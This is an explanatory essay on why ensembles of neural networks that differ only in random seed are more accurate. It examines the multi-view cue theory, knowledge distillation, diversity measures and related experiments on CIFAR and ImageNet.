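Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves accuracy, even if the networks differ only in their random seeds. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed an explanation in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). They assume that most examples show several cues for their class, any one of which is enough to identify it, and they call such data multi-view. Each network learns some of the cues, depending on its random starting weights, and memorises the training examples that lack them. An ensemble is more accurate because its members together learn more of the cues than any one of them does.

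### A case with two cues per class

Suppose we train several networks to tell cars from boats. Cars have wheels and headlights, and boats have masts and hulls. Both cues are visible in 80% of photographs, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. Each network learns one cue per class at random and guesses if that cue is hidden.

A single network classifies the 80% correctly, along with the 10% that show only the cue it has learned. It guesses on the remaining 10% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 95%.

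Now average the scores of three such networks. For each class, the probability that all three have learned the same cue is 1/4. In that case the ensemble scores 95% on the class, like any of its members. Otherwise it has both cues and makes no mistakes. Its average accuracy is therefore 98.75%, and for $K$ networks the formula is

$$1-\frac{0.1}{2^{K}} .$$

This assumes that a network favors no class when its cue is hidden, so it doesn't outweigh a network whose cue is visible. If each network had to pick a class and guessed at random when its cue was hidden, a majority vote of three would be right only 96.9% of the time.

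Allen-Zhu and Li describe nearly the same case but put a single network's accuracy at 90%, because they count every example that lacks the learned cue as an error. This approximation is better when there are many classes, since a random guess is then usually wrong.

### What the theorems assume

The formal version has $k$ classes, where $k$ is large, and two cues per class. An input consists of $k^2$ patches, like the pieces of an image. Each cue is a fixed direction perpendicular to all the others. Cues appear in a few patches each, and the remaining patches contain noise. In most examples, both cues of the correct class are strong. In a small share $\mu$ of examples, one is strong and the other is very faint. Weaker traces of other classes' cues can also appear.

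The training set has $k^{1.2}/\mu$ examples, of which about $k^{0.2}$ per class have only one strong cue. For 1,000 classes, that is about four per class, too few for the network to learn the missing cue from them.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied a network with one hidden convolutional layer, trained from small random weights using gradient descent and cross-entropy loss. They proved that a single network of this kind almost always reaches zero training error but has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. An ensemble of a modest number of these networks has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$.

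A network learns only one cue per class partly because of its activation function, a smoothed ReLU. In the main version of the theorem, its output for a weak input $z$ is proportional to $z^4$, so its slope is proportional to $z^3$. A neuron's response to a cue therefore grows roughly as

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=z^3,\qquad z(t)=\frac{z_0}{\sqrt{1-2z_0^2\,t}},$$

in suitable units, for as long as the response is small. If the starting responses to wheels and headlights are 0.011 and 0.010, the response to wheels takes off at about $t=4{,}130$. By then the response to headlights has risen only to 0.024. Gradient starvation does the rest once most cars are classified with a large margin. The network fits the few remaining cars by memorising their noise.

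The theorem holds when one cue is somewhat stronger than the other, because random starting weights can still reverse the order. It doesn't cover the large imbalances that Shah and colleagues tested, where every member of an ensemble relied on the same simple cue.

### How distillation passes on cues

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the scores of a teacher, which may be an ensemble. These scores contain more information than the label. Suppose a photograph of a car also contains a faint trace of a mast. An ensemble that has learned both cues for each class, such as hulls and masts for boats, might score "car" at 2 and "boat" at 0.1, while a network that detects boats only by their hulls would score "boat" at 0. To match the ensemble, a student has to learn to detect masts, even though it would classify the car correctly without them. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that in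 their model a student can match the ensemble's error bound of $0.001\mu$. This explanation requires training images to contain such traces of other classes.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. The student learns the teacher's cues in addition to its own. If each network learns a random half of the cues on its own, the two together cover three quarters of them, so the test error should fall from about $0.5\mu$ to about $0.25\mu$. The theorem gives $0.26\mu$, assuming also that the two cues of each class are equally strong.

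### Experiments on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100, using ResNets with close to 100% training accuracy. In the table, the final 2 in "ResNet-28-2" and "ResNet-34-2" means the network is twice the usual width.

| Network | One network | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained jointly | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
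| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% |

Ensembles were between 4.5 and 5.2 percentage points more accurate than their members. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was below half a point, so the gain didn't come from making up for a few failed training runs. Training the networks jointly under a single loss did worse than training one network.

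Distillation recovered only 40% to 56% of the ensemble's gain, whereas the theorem predicts nearly all of it. Averaging ten distilled ResNet-34s also raised accuracy from 73.6% to 75.6%, although by the theorem it should not help, because each distilled network should already have every cue. Either distillation failed to pass on some cues, or part of the gain comes from averaging out independent errors.

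Lazy training gave the opposite pattern. One such network scored 69.2% on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten scored 73.3%, and ten trained jointly scored 74.7%, but distilling the ensemble into one network gave only 68.8%. In lazy training, a network can only recombine the features it had at the start, so distillation cannot give it the features of other networks. Distillation does work in ordinary networks, which suggests that they were already able to represent what they learn from the ensemble.

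Ensembles did not improve accuracy on synthetic inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions, even though accuracy there varied more between seeds. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that ensembles need data with several cues. The result shows that using different seeds isn't enough for an ensemble to improve accuracy, but photographs differ from Gaussian inputs in many ways besides having several cues.

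They also tested for repeated cues by training new networks on the output of a middle layer. With all 64 channels of that output, a single ResNet-28-2 scored 76.1% and an ensemble 79.6%. With one eighth of the channels, the single network fell to 69.2% but the ensemble only to 78.2%. When they averaged the channels in groups of eight, the ensemble fell to 72.9%. This suggests that different channels carry overlapping information and that an ensemble can combine information that its individual members lack. Because the experimenters removed the channels, the result doesn't show that ordinary training makes networks drop different cues.

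More direct evidence comes from heatmaps of ten separately trained ResNet-34s, which highlight different parts of the same cars. The heatmaps cover only a few images, and a highlighted region isn't proof that the network would fail without it.

### Repeating self-distillation

If self-distillation adds the teacher's cues to the student's, using each student as the next teacher should add still more. In the idealised case, every round would halve the error caused by missing cues. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested three rounds on CIFAR-10. A ResNet18's accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. With stronger data augmentation, it went from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%.

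Accuracy fluctuated in most of Pham and colleagues' other settings, and they concluded that the multi-view theory might not be a sufficient explanation. The steady rise with augmentation fits the theory better, but all these differences are small and come from three runs each. Pham and colleagues also chose each round's network by its test accuracy, which makes small gains harder to interpret. They found that an ensemble always outperformed the student distilled from it, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100.

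Pham and colleagues proposed that self-distillation works by finding flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On CIFAR-10, the first student was flatter than its teacher. It was also flatter than a network trained with SAM, a method that seeks flat minima directly, but the SAM network was more accurate, at 96.25%. On SVHN, the first student was more accurate than its teacher but slightly less flat. Flatness doesn't reliably predict these gains either.

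Other accounts of ensembles don't involve cues. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets an ensemble as exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior learned from the data.

### Measures of diversity

To find out what seeds change, researchers first need a measure of how much the members of an ensemble differ. Most measures compare predictions:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
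| Disagreement | share of inputs for which two networks predict different classes |
| Error inconsistency | share of inputs that exactly one of two networks classifies correctly |
| Variance | variance of the predicted probabilities across networks, summed over classes |
| Jensen gap | average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble |
| Mutual information | entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions |

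Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. Mutual information is therefore high when the networks are each confident but favour different classes, and zero when they all give the same probabilities.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that for this score, the benefit of averaging, called the Jensen gap, equals the variance of the networks' predictions, which measures their diversity. Suppose two networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. The averaged prediction, 0.7, has a score of 0.18, so the gap is 0.08. The variance is also 0.08, the sum of 0.04 for each class. The two are equal whether the networks differ because they use different cues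 or because one of them is noisy.

More diversity does not always help, either. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles, many with a loss term that encouraged or discouraged diversity. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet 18, and discouraging it was often harmless. They also combined 304 separately trained networks into more than 1,000 ensembles. Using more powerful networks helped these ensembles more than mixing architectures did, even though the powerful networks were less diverse.

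They attribute the harm to confident, correct predictions. If every member gives the right class a probability of 99%, the predictions can only become more diverse if some of them get worse. But networks that make similar predictions can still rely on different cues, such as wheels in one and headlights in another.

### Different features or only different errors

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four ImageNet networks from different random starting weights, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For every neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most strongly on validation images. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. They concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also has some that others lack.

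When a neuron in one network has no close match in another, a group of neurons in the second network may still represent its feature. For example, one network might use six neurons to describe faces and another five, leaving the sixth without a close match. Li and colleagues found evidence that networks learn similar subspaces but with different axes. The worst matches in their study are therefore candidates for missing features, and researchers can check them by predicting each neuron from many neurons in the other network.

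Comparing networks' predictions gives clearer evidence that seeds matter, but less information about why. In *Deep Ensembles* (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan measured how often networks disagreed and divided this by the error rate, since less accurate networks have more room to disagree. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more than perturbed copies of one trained network, and more than checkpoints from a single run. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) similarly reports that ResNets and VGGs from the same minimum shared more mistakes than those from different starting weights, and that ensembles of networks from different starting weights were more accurate.

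Networks that differ only in random seed make more similar mistakes than networks that differ in most other training choices. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared an ImageNet ResNet-50 with networks that differed from it in seed, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. Errors became less correlated in that order. The largest benefit came from combining the ResNet-50 with ALIGN, a model trained on a different dataset of images and text. Alone, the ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they scored 83.4%.

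They also tested features by applying a linear classifier to a mixture of features from two networks. To reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet, pairs that differed only in seed needed 2,304 features on average, more than the 2,048 in one ResNet-50. Pairs with different architectures needed 1,392, and pairs with different training data needed 512. Some of this reduction may occur because the second model encodes its information in fewer features. Still, the result is little evidence that a new seed adds many useful features for the original task.

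The confidence measurements by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the multi-view theory. If one network can detect its cue in a photograph and another cannot, the network that answers correctly should usually be more confident. They found this for models trained on different data. But when two networks differed only in random seed, neither was noticeably more confident than the other on the images it alone classified correctly. That looks more like two networks making different errors on borderline images than like two networks using different cues.

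Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble and a larger single network improve predictions on much the same images. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet18s with one wider network that performed nearly as well, and measured how much each improved on a single ResNet18. The improvements per image had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Subtracting the same ResNet18's score from both produces some correlation by itself, but the improvements were also about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles. The gain therefore isn't unique to combining networks, though this doesn't refute the multi-view theory, because a larger network might also learn more cues.

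The same study found that an ensemble did only as well on corrupted or newly collected images as one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. If the members' cues failed independently, the ensemble should have done better than that. But these datasets didn't hide one cue at a time, so they may have weakened several cues together.

In some settings, changing the seed has almost no effect on a model's outputs. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of weights added to a frozen network. Adapters from different seeds had nearly perpendicular weights, with a cosine of 0.026, but their effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. Adding seeds stopped helping after about 12 members, while a different base network still improved accuracy. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a similar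 finding that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, tended to converge to similar functions from different starting weights.

### Many unreliable cues

An ensemble can also benefit if its members rely on different misleading cues. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give an example with three classes. In the training photographs, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One network uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, their scores are:

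| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network that uses fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their average is right, because they agree on the animal's shape and are misled toward different classes.

In their model of changed data, each misleading cue keeps its usual value with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value from the three classes. With the weights in this example and no other noise, a single network is wrong whenever its cue points to a wrong class, which happens with probability $2p/3$. The ensemble is wrong only if both cues point to the same wrong class, which happens with probability $2p^2/9$. For $p=0.6$, the error rate is 40% for one network and 8% for the ensemble. The ensemble can therefore reduce error even if both networks still use misleading cues, as long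 as they use different ones.

Lin and colleagues looked for this effect in CLIP by averaging its weights with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. On five altered versions of ImageNet, the combined network correctly classified many images that both original networks got wrong. Heatmaps suggested that the original networks relied on different parts of an image. On a version of MNIST with several misleading colours, separately trained networks used different colour cues, and their ensemble outperformed the individual networks on changed data.

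The CLIP result is weak evidence about the effect of random seeds, because the two networks had different training data. Independent errors could also explain why the combined network gets some images right that neither network classifies correctly alone. The coloured-digit experiment is more relevant, because the experimenters knew which cues were available.

The members also need similar levels of confidence. If the second network's scores in the table were five times as large, the averages would be 1.2 for "dog", 0.3 for "cow" and 1.5 for "camel", and the ensemble would wrongly choose "camel". Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on altered images. Fine-tuning it with methods that limit confidence raised the combined network's average accuracy by about 1.9 points.

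Lin and colleagues assume that networks keep different features. To support this, they cite neural collapse and the sparsity results of Andriushchenko and colleagues as evidence that networks discard redundant features. Neither finding shows which cues a network has discarded. Collapse also makes differences between networks harder to detect on the training set.

### Why collapsed networks look alike

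Centred kernel alignment is a standard score for comparing the features of two networks. Subtract the average feature vector in each network, and let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the features of images $i$ and $j$ in one network and $L_{ij}$ the same in the other. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

It equals 1 if the two tables of inner products are proportional. Rotating a network's features doesn't change it, so it doesn't require matching individual neurons.

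In a fully collapsed network with $C$ classes of equal size, the features of two training images have inner product $a$ if the images belong to the same class and $-a/(C-1)$ if they don't. A second collapsed network has the same pattern with some other constant in place of $a$, so the two networks' inner products are proportional. Their similarity score on the training set is therefore exactly 1, even if they use entirely different cues.

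The wheel detector and headlight detector share one simplex on the training photographs but respond differently when a cue is hidden. Take four photographs: a car with both cues, a boat with neither, a car with hidden headlights and a car with hidden wheels. Along their common direction, the wheel detector's features are $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and the headlight detector's are $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Both lists average zero and their inner product is zero, so the alignment score is 0. The score is 1 on the training photographs, which include only the first two kinds.

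Diversity of predictions vanishes on the training set too, because every network gives the correct class a probability close to 1. Measuring it therefore requires new inputs, and ordinary test images may not be enough. In the case with two cues per class, two networks that recognize cars by different cues disagree on 10% of car photographs. Two that use the same cue still disagree on 5%, if their predictions are random and independent when that cue is hidden. Photographs that show only a car's wheels separate networks with different cues much more clearly, because a network that has learned wheels classifies all of them correctly and one that has learned headlights only half.

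A general change to the images, such as blur, reveals that networks differ but doesn't identify the cues they use. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared five separately trained networks on satellite images. Their disagreement, measured by mutual information, was 0.023 on clear images, where they looked almost identical, but 0.263 with medium blur and 0.288 with strong blur.

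The total uncertainty of the averaged prediction rose as well, from 0.076 to 0.707 and 0.752. Disagreement between networks accounted for 30% of the uncertainty on clear images and 37% to 38% on blurred ones, so most of the increase in disagreement accompanied a general loss of confidence. Abe and colleagues found the same for photographs. At a given level of uncertainty in the individual networks, ensembles were about equally diverse on familiar and altered images. Blur weakens many cues at once, and networks that all rely on the same cue may make different guesses when it becomes unclear.
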